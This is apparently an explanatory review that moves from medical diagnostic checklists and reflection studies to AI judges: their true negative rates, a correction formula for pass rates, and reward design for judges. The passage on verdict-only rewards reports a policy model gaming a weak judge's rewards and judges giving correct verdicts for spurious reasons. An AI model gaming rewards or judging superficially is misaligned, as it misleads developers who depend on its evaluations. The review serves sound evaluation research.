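Sibbald and colleagues have tested checklists for verifying a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015), Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues propose that such a checklist makes ECG readers look more closely at the key variables, so that they find and fix their mistakes. A general instruction to be analytical doesn't identify those variables.

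Early results favored checklists. AHRQ reports that the ECG checklist reduced errors in several studies, and *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes a trial in which a checklist helped experts verify their diagnoses. The result in experts matters because much of the other evidence comes from students, who have more to learn from a list. However, a later experiment by Sibbald's group compared the ECG checklist with a general debiasing checklist and with no checklist, and neither checklist significantly improved accuracy overall, so it is unclear how reliable the earlier benefit is.

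### Does structured reflection work better?

The first results for reflection were promising but limited. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) had 42 residents in Brazil diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by structured reflection. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods. Reflection improved accuracy on the complex cases and made no difference on the simple ones, but the statistical evidence for this contrast was modest (p < 0.05).

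*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) tested whether reflection could undo availability bias. Thirty-six residents in Rotterdam first evaluated six diagnoses. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others, apparently because the earlier diagnoses were fresh in their minds. When they returned to the lookalike cases and reflected, their score rose to 2.03 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.57). First-year residents had not shown the bias but also improved, from 2.03 to 2.31.

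Everyone in that experiment got a second attempt at the lookalike cases, so the second attempt might have helped even without any structure. *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues) tested this with 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss internal medicine exam. They gave a quick diagnosis for each of eight hard cases and then returned to the case. One group got no instructions for the second look. The other groups had to list findings that supported their diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

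Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1, and the four groups did not differ significantly. The group without instructions went from 0.21 to 0.23. The group that looked for supporting findings improved the most, from 0.24 to 0.31, although the researchers had expected looking for contradictory findings to help more. Some of the improvement may only have made up for a rushed first diagnosis, which the researchers had asked for as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy.

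The physicians in *Think Twice* did not have to name alternative diagnoses. Mamede and colleagues suggest that this is why these physicians improved less than doctors in earlier studies, who spent five to seven minutes reflecting on a case, compared with about two in *Think Twice*.

Lambe and colleagues found no evidence that asking for alternatives improves diagnosis. They gave 186 medical students four cases. A control group wrote down a first impression, while two other groups were asked for either two or six alternatives as part of structured reflection. The final diagnosis was right 47% of the time in the control group, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six, but these differences were not statistically significant. Students asked for six alternatives came up with only about three on average.

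Lambe and colleagues offer two explanations. Students may already reason slowly and analytically, even when asked for a first impression, so reflection helps them less than it helps experienced doctors. The cases were also hard but not complex, because no patient had a second disease.

Bass and colleagues found by far the largest improvement, but it is also the hardest to interpret. After participants analysed their initial hypotheses, diagnostic accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% among nine experienced kidney specialists and from 40% to 70% among six residents. But participants also received more information about the patient between the two diagnoses, and no group received that information without instructions on how to analyse it. The new information could therefore account for much of the improvement. When asked to draw a diagnostic scheme, one of the two methods tested, the specialists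 failed to do so in 70% of cases, yet they did no worse than with the other method.

### Thinking of the right answer and rejecting it

Students in Lambe and colleagues' reflection groups wrote down the right diagnosis, as either their first idea or an alternative, in about 71% of cases, but chose it in only about 41%. In roughly three cases out of ten, then, they named the right diagnosis and chose a different one. Making doctors name alternatives should fix many of their errors if they mainly go wrong by failing to think of the right diagnosis, but it would not be enough in cases like these.

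The students whom Kämmer and colleagues told to list alternatives show a smaller gap, between 69% and 53%. Some gap is inevitable, because listing several diagnoses raises the chance of including the right one, and a lucky guess doesn't help much if the student can't tell that it is right.

The students needed to know which findings distinguish one disease from another, and asking them for more candidate diagnoses won't teach them that. This fits the view that missing knowledge causes many of the errors blamed on premature closure. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria tried to supply that knowledge in advance. They randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to compare and contrast the diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. Later, after seeing a case of one disease, residents who had not studied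 the relevant group were twice as likely to misdiagnose a similar case as that disease as those who had.

### The average effect

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. The results varied a lot, partly because three of the studies had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. Without those three, the average improvement was a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

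Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. In Lambe and colleagues' control group, students' scores had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so an effect of 0.20 would raise average accuracy by about 5 points, from 47% to about 52%.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, found a larger effect for guided reflection, at 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52). It covered studies published from 2000 to 2016, so it did not include the later null results from Lambe and colleagues. The 2022 analysis also focused on tools for use at work, whereas earlier estimates combined these with teaching tools.

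Both estimates probably overstate the tools' benefit somewhat. AHRQ notes that most checklist experiments use difficult cases and inexperienced participants, and require people to use the checklist every time. Doctors in a busy clinic see many easy cases and may not use the checklist.

*Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a 2026 narrative review, also says that many current debiasing methods have limited or no benefit.

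The 2022 analysis also found no significant differences between subgroups, which is a reason for caution about every explanation of when the tools work. That includes the claim that content-specific checklists work better than general ones, which is based on a few direct comparisons. AHRQ itself calls the evidence thin.

### What the tools cost

Reconsidering a diagnosis can make it worse. The students in Lambe and colleagues' reflection groups changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. The doctors in Bass and colleagues' study also changed about a third of their diagnoses, and 96% of those changes were corrections, but they had new information and the students did not. In the Iowa trial, no physician abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading the card.

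A tool meant to stop people settling on a diagnosis too early can also make them more confident without making them more accurate. Students with a list that lacked the right answer were about 10 points more confident than the control group, even after adjustment for case difficulty, and were right slightly less often.

Reading the Iowa cards took 80 seconds on average, and the lists in Berlin added between 53 and 81 seconds per case. Full structured reflection took several minutes, which Mamede and colleagues consider too long for ordinary practice. These methods could also lead to extra tests, although the Iowa cards prompted only one.

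Doctors could save time by reflecting only on hard cases, but they would have to recognise which cases are hard. In an editorial quoted by Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Pauker and Wong agree that reflection must be selective to be practical. They also say that nobody has shown how to tell when a mental shortcut is going wrong. Doctors' confidence was no guide in the endocrinology study.

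### Conditions to test elsewhere

The trials suggest five conditions for a tool to work. Some have better support than others, but researchers could test each of them on other decision-makers, including AI judges.

1. The first answer is often wrong. A tool should help on hard cases and do little on easy ones, where it may even lower accuracy. A fair test reports the two separately and counts changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

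2. The tool supplies something the decision-maker lacked. A checklist that names the relevant problem should do better than general advice of the same length, and should lose most of its advantage when that item is removed. This has the clearest experimental support, from the lists with and without the right diagnosis.

3. The decision-maker can go back to the evidence. Mamede and colleagues point to an experiment in which reflection helped physicians who could review the patient's findings but not those who couldn't. Access isn't enough by itself, since the students in Lambe and colleagues' study could reread the case and still did not improve.

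4. The decision-maker can tell which alternative is right. Researchers can check this by comparing how often the right answer appears among the alternatives with how often it becomes the final choice. If the gap is large, asking for still more alternatives is unlikely to help.

5. The tool does better than a plain second look. The comparison group should get the same evidence and the same amount of time to reconsider, but no checklist or instructions. Without such a group, a benefit from trying again could pass for a benefit of the tool.

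## How often do AI judges pass seriously flawed work?

Researchers have found that AI judges reject anywhere from under 25% to about 97% of flawed work. This share, called the true negative rate, is a better guide to how many flaws a judge misses than its overall accuracy. Because most of the work is usually sound, a judge can give the right verdict nine times in ten and still pass most of the flawed work it sees. Some judges make the opposite mistake and reject a lot of sound work. Strong models that have something to compare the work against, such as a marking scheme, seem to make the best judges.

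Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of work have a disqualifying flaw. A judge accepts 96% of the sound work (its true positive rate) and rejects 25% of the flawed work.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Flawed work | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge gets 889 of 1,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 88.9%, but it passes 75 of the 100 flawed items. A judge that accepted everything would be 90% accurate. Keeping only the items that the first judge accepts lowers the share of flawed work only from 10% to 8%.

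Anyone relying on this judge will overrate whoever produced the work, since it passes 93.9% of the items when only 90% are sound.

### Correcting the pass rate

A developer who knows both of the judge's rates can recover the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimates based on imperfect tests:

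true pass rate = (reported pass rate + true negative rate − 1) ÷ (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.189 ÷ 0.21 = 0.90.

The formula reverses the calculation that produces the reported figure. The judge accepts 96% of the sound work and 75% of the flawed work, so it passes 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.939 of the total.

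The same judge can also make good work look worse than it is. If 98% of the items were sound, it would pass only about 95.6% of them all, because it would reject more sound items than it would pass flawed ones. Its pass rate is higher than the share of sound work when that share is below about 95%, and lower when the share is above that.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the judge's rates from a human-labelled sample, and small errors in those estimates can change the result a lot when the judge is weak. If the developer estimated the true positive rate as 95% instead of 96%, the formula would give 94.5% instead of 90%. Lee and colleagues therefore add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. For a better judge, with a true positive rate of 90%, a true negative rate of 70% and a reported pass rate of 30%, they calculate that it takes about 200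 labelled examples to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

The correction fixes only the average. The developer learns that about 75 flawed items got through, but not which ones. That is enough to report a benchmark score, but it doesn't help much when the judge filters training data or supplies rewards.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

The rates in the example are close to those that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured in *Beyond Consensus*. They gave 14 language models 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and asked for feedback to help the students fix their mistakes. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, marking an item as invalid if the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program. About 7.5% of the nearly 6,000 items were invalid. All 14 models then judged the feedback.

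Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, its accuracy would be only about 82%, compared with about 91% for a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback. A developer who chose a judge by accuracy would therefore not choose the one that caught the most errors.

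A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead let any four judges veto an item, that share rose to 30.9%, and 95.5% of the valid feedback was still accepted. They had chosen the threshold of four using the human labels, so this improvement also depended on labelled examples.

Rare failures are hard for people to find too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), panels of AI judges and crowdworkers tried to identify low-quality texts, which are increasingly uncommon in the output of language models. The task was difficult for both, though the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models agreed with the developers' own judgments more than panels of cheaper models did.

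The lowest detection rates come from a commercial product. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the product's automatic check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none.

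These numbers are weak evidence about the judge because its scores did not affect whether a conversation passed. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes did not affect the result either.

The correction formula also fails for a check that never rejects anything. Such a check has a true positive rate of 100%, a true negative rate of 0% and a reported pass rate of 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. The developer can't learn anything about the number of defects from this check, however many conversations it covers.

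### Weak proofs with high marks

Judges that give scores can be too generous without accepting the work outright. For *RefGrader* (2025), Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade solutions to olympiad problems from 0 to 7 without a reference solution. Human graders had already scored both sets of solutions, one with 90 by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and the other with 385 by a range of models.

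The scores were off by an average of 1.8 points on the first set and 2.3 on the second. On the second set, Gemini came within one point of the human grade only 32% of the time, whereas always giving the most common grade would have done so 56% of the time. Most of the excess points went to weak and partly correct proofs, which humans had given between 0 and 4 points.

But Mahdavi and colleagues also found that the grader was good at separating correct proofs from incorrect ones. A proof that deserves 1 point but receives 3 still counts as a failed proof. This overscoring does more damage when developers use the scores as rewards or to rank proofs, since it shrinks the gap between the scores of bad and good work.

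Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much AI graders improve when given a reference solution or a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose points. Experts scored 435 proofs that AI models had written for 145 competition problems. Six models then graded the proofs with one of these aids, both or neither. The table shows how far the average AI score was above or below the experts' score, on a scale of 0 to 7.

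| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all six graders gave marks that were too high. A marking scheme removed most of the excess and made o3 and GPT-5 slightly too strict. A reference solution alone helped less, and barely helped DeepSeek-R1. Oddly, every grader gave higher marks with both than with the marking scheme alone.

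Some of the improvement may come from the grader using the same marking schemes as the experts. A grader that knows an incomplete argument is worth 2 points will match the experts' scores better even if it doesn't find any more flaws.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether better graders make better choices by having judges pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. A basic judge that only said whether a proof was correct chose proofs that scored 2.48 points on average. Their best grader, which used both documents and combined several runs, chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points, and human experts would have chosen proofs that averaged 4.62. The basic judge probably did worse partly because yes-or-no verdicts can't rank the proofs it accepts.

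### Judges that reject sound work

A judge with a reference answer can also be stricter than people. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), Chae, Yeom and colleagues collected questions about South Korean fire-safety law that the National Fire Agency had answered officially. GPT-4o answered the questions, then judged its answers by comparing them with the official ones. It had to reply with only a 1 if an answer was correct and sufficiently complete, or a 0 if it wasn't. Two of the researchers rated the same answers independently.

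The human raters considered 72.0% of the answers correct and 28.0% incorrect. The judge passed incorrect answers amounting to 0.9% of the total, so its true negative rate was about 97%. It rejected correct answers amounting to 10.8% of the total, so its true positive rate was 85%. Its reported pass rate was therefore 62.1%, almost ten points too low. The correction formula also works when the reported rate is too low, and here it gives 72%.

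The answers the judge wrongly rejected mostly came from questions with short official answers. GPT-4o had given more specific details than the agency, and the judge treated the additions as errors. The few bad answers it passed tended to be generic and left out specifics, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

Other judges reject sound work even without a reference answer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked 24 models to check 300 short proofs in formal logic. Half of the proofs were correct, according to a computer program that checked every step. The models also had to identify the first error in any proof they rejected.

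DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs. Since it accepted only nine, it must have caught at least 94% of the flawed ones, but its high true negative rate came with a low true positive rate, and overall it did no better than guessing. GPT-4o and Grok-3 also had a strong tendency to find fault with correct proofs. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, accepted 84% of the proofs, so it must have passed at least about two thirds of the flawed ones.

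The strongest models judged both correct and flawed proofs well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 97% of the proofs, and several others reached about 95%. Their mistakes were more often missed flaws than false alarms. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly rejected a proof, they always found the first error in it.

Some rejections of sound proofs came from misapplying a rule. One rule requires two formulas, one of which is the negation of the other, and the instructions allowed either order. GPT-5.2 sometimes rejected a step because the formulas were in the "wrong" order, but accepted the same pattern in other proofs.

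In another case, GPT-4.1 marked a sound proof as incorrect and then had to describe the error. It considered several objections, found that none held up, and concluded that the proof was correct, but it left its verdict as incorrect. This looks a lot like premature closure on a rejection, so judges that close too early may sometimes be too strict rather than too lenient.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also gave four of the strongest models 50 much longer proofs, of 720 to 987 steps. Nine contained a single planted error each. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% of its verdicts correct, but accepting every proof would have scored 82%. GPT-5.4 got 48% right. At most nine of its 26 wrong verdicts could have been missed errors, so at least 17 were rejections of sound proofs.

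*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) used a less clear-cut task, asking four chatbots 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two researchers labelled the answers by whether they upheld the relevant right. One question was whether the state should let a prisoner on death row volunteer for medical experiments. ChatGPT said yes, citing the prisoner's consent, and the researchers labelled this a violation.

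Raad and colleagues then had four models judge the clear-cut answers without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge with more false alarms than misses. With a prompt that named the declaration's main principles, it wrongly flagged 252 acceptable answers (about 11%) and missed 112 violations (about 10%). These rates are similar, so it was hardly biased towards rejection. The counts differ mainly because there were about twice as many acceptable answers as violations.

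Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, was far more lenient. It missed 318 of the 428 violations it judged and wrongly flagged only 16 acceptable answers. Its safety filter had stopped it from judging many of the other answers, and was more likely to block violations. GPT-4o-mini was also stricter than Fanar on the borderline answers, which the researchers had labelled partly acceptable. It called 62% of them violations, while Fanar accepted 91%.

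### What separates lenient judges from strict ones?

| Study | Judge | Share of work with flaws | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Most of the 14 models | 7.5% | Over 96% | Under 25% |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 84% | 54% |
| Raad and colleagues | Fanar | 19% | 99% | 26% |
| Raad and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 93% | 79% |
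| Raad and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 91% | 82% |
| Raad and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 89% | 90% |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o with the official answer | 28% | 85% | 97% |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | At most 6% | At least 94% |

The best-supported explanation is that judges do better when they have something to compare the work with. Ma and colleagues gave the same proofs to the same models with and without a marking scheme, so differences in task or model can't explain the result. The legal judge's result fits this explanation, but that judge wasn't tested without the official answer. The kind of comparison material also matters. A reference answer wouldn't expose the invalid step in the earlier proof about n² − 1, but a marking scheme that awarded points for showing that k(k + 1) is even would direct the judge to it.

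Stronger models are usually better judges. On the short logic proofs, accuracy ranged from 46% for DeepSeek-V3 to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the very low true negative rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better on the same tasks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a test in which a judge should change its verdict after a fallacy is planted in an answer. The median language model from 2026 reacted correctly in 93% of cases. Planted fallacies may be easier to notice than mistakes a model makes naturally, so the rate for natural mistakes may be lower.

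Models that produce good work can still judge work poorly. Jain and colleagues found poor true negative rates even among models that rank highly in human preference ratings. On the long logic proofs, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, although it was better at filling gaps in proofs and restoring hidden parts of them.

The judges that missed the most flaws also tended to work on tasks where flaws were rare, but rarity probably doesn't fully explain the misses. The true negative rate counts only flawed items, so adding sound work doesn't automatically lower it. A judge that sees one item at a time also can't tell that most of the others were fine. The proof results don't fit this explanation either. Graders were too generous with the proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, even though most of those proofs were weak. Only 18% of the long logic proofs had an error, yet the models rejected too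 many of the sound ones.

The rarity of flawed work could matter more during training. If 90% of the training examples are sound and the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge that accepts everything earns 90% of the maximum reward. Developers can avoid this by using equal numbers of sound and flawed examples.

A judge can find some flaws only by comparing distant parts of the work. One customer of the ordering agent asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To see the danger, the judge had to remember which items contained dairy. Zhang and colleagues rate the detection of flaws like this as low or close to zero. They rate detection as medium for flaws within one message, such as a reply in the wrong language.

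This difference is plausible, but their own data make it hard to assess. Of the judge's 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, which mostly involve more than one message. The judge seems to have detected many of these problems but had no suitable category for them. It could score only how well the agent understood the customer, matched the brand's tone and personalised its replies, and it filed 113 of the 114 under tone.

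The logic proofs are also mixed evidence. Accuracy barely changed with length for proofs of up to about 50 steps, but fell sharply on proofs with hundreds of steps and many nested assumptions. Many of the errors on the long proofs were false alarms, so keeping track of more material can make a judge reject sound work as well as miss flaws.

### Misses without a known cause

All of these rates count missed flaws without showing whether the judge stopped checking too soon, lacked knowledge or was simply too generous.

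Fanar's results suggest that leniency can be part of the problem. Its true negative rate rose from 26% to 45% when Raad and colleagues added four examples of correct judgments to the prompt. The examples probably taught the model little about human rights and more likely changed how serious a problem had to be before Fanar called it a violation. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because Fanar's safety filter blocked a slightly different set of answers each time.

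The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the differences between studies in any simple way either. Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored weak proofs even when Mahdavi and colleagues gave it the largest reasoning budget available, while the legal judge wrote a single character and passed almost no wrong answers. Checking a short answer against an official one is much easier than finding the gap in an olympiad proof, so a fair test would have to vary how long the same judge reasons about the same work.

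## What happens to a judge's reasoning when only its verdict is rewarded?

When developers reward a judge only for its verdicts, its stated reasons often get worse. In the clearest experiment, the judge's reasons came to match fewer of the points people had made, and most praised the winning answer without comparing it with the other one. A second study found a similar decline in one model but almost none in a smaller one. Rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts reverses the decline. Worse reasons may not mean more missed flaws, because one judge rewarded almost entirely for its verdicts became better at rejecting flawed proofs.

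### Equal rewards for different reasons

The verdict-only reward for a single judgment is:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and R = 0 if it doesn't

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that the average reward over many judgments is just the probability that the judge gives the right verdict.

A judge that checks the facts and a judge that guesses from the formatting both receive an average reward of 0.8 if each is right 80% of the time.

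A judge that gives scores can have the same problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and an expert's. Suppose an expert gave the earlier proof about n² − 1 a 0 because the inference in line 3 is invalid. A judge that gives a 0 for that reason earns the full reward, but so does one that gives a 0 because of an imaginary algebra mistake in line 2.

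Under the formula, nothing in the reward keeps the judge's reasons from getting worse, but that doesn't mean they will. If checking an answer and guessing from its formatting get the same reward, the reward doesn't push the judge towards either. Guessing would need some other advantage for the judge to favor it, such as being easier to learn. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens in practice.

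### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, needed a way to score reasons separately from verdicts. They started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts recorded and explained their preferences between paired answers. They told GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, keep only specific problems or errors, and merge duplicates. This produced 1,000 cases in coding, science, general conversation and languages other than English, with an average of 4.4 points each. The researchers read 93 cases and found the points faithful to the original explanations.

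The judge lists its own reasons, with the most important first, and then names a winner. Another language model compares this list with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that says one answer is illogical without saying where scores 0. Each reason can match only one human point, so a judge can't get credit for several points with one broad remark. The score for a case is:

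rationale consistency = total score of the best set of matches ÷ number of human points

In the earlier slogan example, human experts noted that the losing slogans left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the character limit, and that the winning slogans left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 made three of these four points and scored 75%, while o3-mini made none and scored 0%.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models in this way. The best matched only about 40% of the human experts' points. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two models picked the right winner about equally often. A low score doesn't always mean poor judgment, because the score doesn't count valid reasons that the experts didn't mention.

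### More praise and less comparison

The researchers then trained judges with two rewards, keeping everything else the same. One reward depended only on the verdict, while the other also depended on how well the judge's reasons matched the human points.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 cases | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
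| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that only praise one answer | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The last row comes from a separate check in which DeepSeek-R1 labelled the flaws in each reason. The verdict-only judge also relied more on style and made more claims that nobody could verify from the two answers. Before training, most of its reasons cited concrete evidence, such as the exact location of an error. Afterwards, it more often made vague statements, such as that the code had a logical error or that one answer was more detailed.

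During training, the two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, even as their reasons grew more different. Wang and colleagues conclude that the verdict-only judge dropped laborious checking because simpler cues earned nearly the same reward. They also read the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it, without a real comparison.

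If they are right, this is very close to premature closure. It happened without a length penalty, so it may not require pressure to be brief.

But the judge could have compared the two answers properly and then written only about the winner. The two main results may also partly measure the same change in style. When GPT-5 prepared the human points, it kept only criticisms, so a judge that switches from criticising the loser to praising the winner will tend to match fewer of those points, even if it checks as much as before.

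### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *R-Align* using a measure they call spurious correctness, which is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose stated reasons miss the real grounds for the verdict. If a judge gets 75 of 100 verdicts right but gives the wrong reasons for 30 of those 75, its spurious correctness is 30 ÷ 75, or 40%.

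In one example, someone writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list of advice. The other explains the role of a part of the brain and tells the person to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but because of its bulleted list rather than its sympathy.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each pair of answers in three benchmarks, then check whether the judge's rationale contained the same decisive reasons. The table shows spurious correctness (lower is better) for the 14-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model before and after training.

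| Judge | Reward | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B | Verdict only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 14B | Verdict and reasons | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| 8B | Before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B | Verdict only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 8B | Verdict and reasons | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the 14B judge's reasons clearly worse on all three benchmarks, while raising its accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. On HelpSteer3, the judge gave both the right verdict and the right reasons in 40.1% of all cases, down from 44.5%.

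The 8B judge's reasoning hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2% while spurious correctness stayed about the same, so it gave the right verdict for the right reasons in 66.1% of cases, up from 62.4%. The smaller judge's reasoning may have suffered less because it was worse to begin with. After verdict-only training, the two judges had similar levels of spurious correctness.

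### Does it matter if the verdicts are right?

A judge's reasons can matter even when people only use its verdicts. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B got 74.7% of verdicts right and Qwen3-14B got 74.1%, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 59.0%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then used rewards from each judge to train the same smaller model. The rewards rose steadily in both cases. The model kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding and general ability when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its performance collapsed when the judge was RRM-32B. It had apparently learned to produce answers that RRM-32B rewarded even though they were no longer good.

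The two judges also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not explain the whole difference. A better comparison uses judges that started from the same 14B model and differed only in their reward. Models that learned from the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4 points across eight benchmarks, while models that learned from the judge also rewarded for its reasons averaged 61.7. Models that learned from the original 14B model, which had no training as a judge, averaged 59.1, so verdict-only training made it barely more useful as a source of rewards.

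### Thinking and non-thinking judges

Several of the models that Lai and colleagues tested come in two versions, one of which reasons at length before answering. The table shows spurious correctness first for the non-thinking version, then for the thinking version.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5% → 11.7% | 10.3% → 3.4% | 19.6% → 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% → 12.5% | 9.4% → 5.1% | 14.5% → 8.7% |
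| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% → 34.9% | 27.4% → 19.3% | 44.8% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 29.5% | 13.9% → 18.9% | 24.0% → 26.2% |

The thinking version gave better reasons in three of the four pairs. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave worse reasons with thinking on every benchmark, although its verdicts were slightly more accurate.

The verdicts changed much less. GPT-5's thinking version was a little less accurate than the non-thinking one on all three benchmarks, even though its spurious correctness was far lower. Longer reasoning seems to help most judges explain their choice between two answers, but it doesn't necessarily help them choose more accurately.

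This is only indirect evidence about the effect of shorter reasoning, because the two versions of a model can differ in training as well as in how much they write. Qwen3-4B's versions, for example, are separate models. A cleaner test would limit how long one judge can reason and change nothing else.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

The simplest fix is to multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons. Wang and colleagues based this score on how many of the points people made are matched by the judge, and how high the matches appear in the judge's list. If people made four points and the judge's first and third points match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or about 0.42. If the matches are fourth and fifth instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or about 0.16.

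In the earlier example, five of eight attempts named the right winner, and a verdict-only reward gave each of those five a weight of about +0.77 in training. If their reason scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, these are also their rewards after multiplication, and the three wrong attempts still get 0. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so the weights of the right attempts become about +1.86, +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −0.85. Training now discourages a right verdict with no good reasons as strongly as a wrong verdict.

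Rewarding the judge's reasons along with its verdict improved both. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, the 14B judge scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict-only reward. A larger judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

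Lai and colleagues used a stricter rule: the judge earned a reward of 1 only if its verdict was right and a grading model accepted its reasons. The grader during training was GPT-OSS-120B. When it acted as a judge on HelpSteer3, it gave the wrong reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts. It could still be a useful grader, because comparing a rationale with a reference is easier than finding the reasons without one.

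#### Checking reasons without a reference

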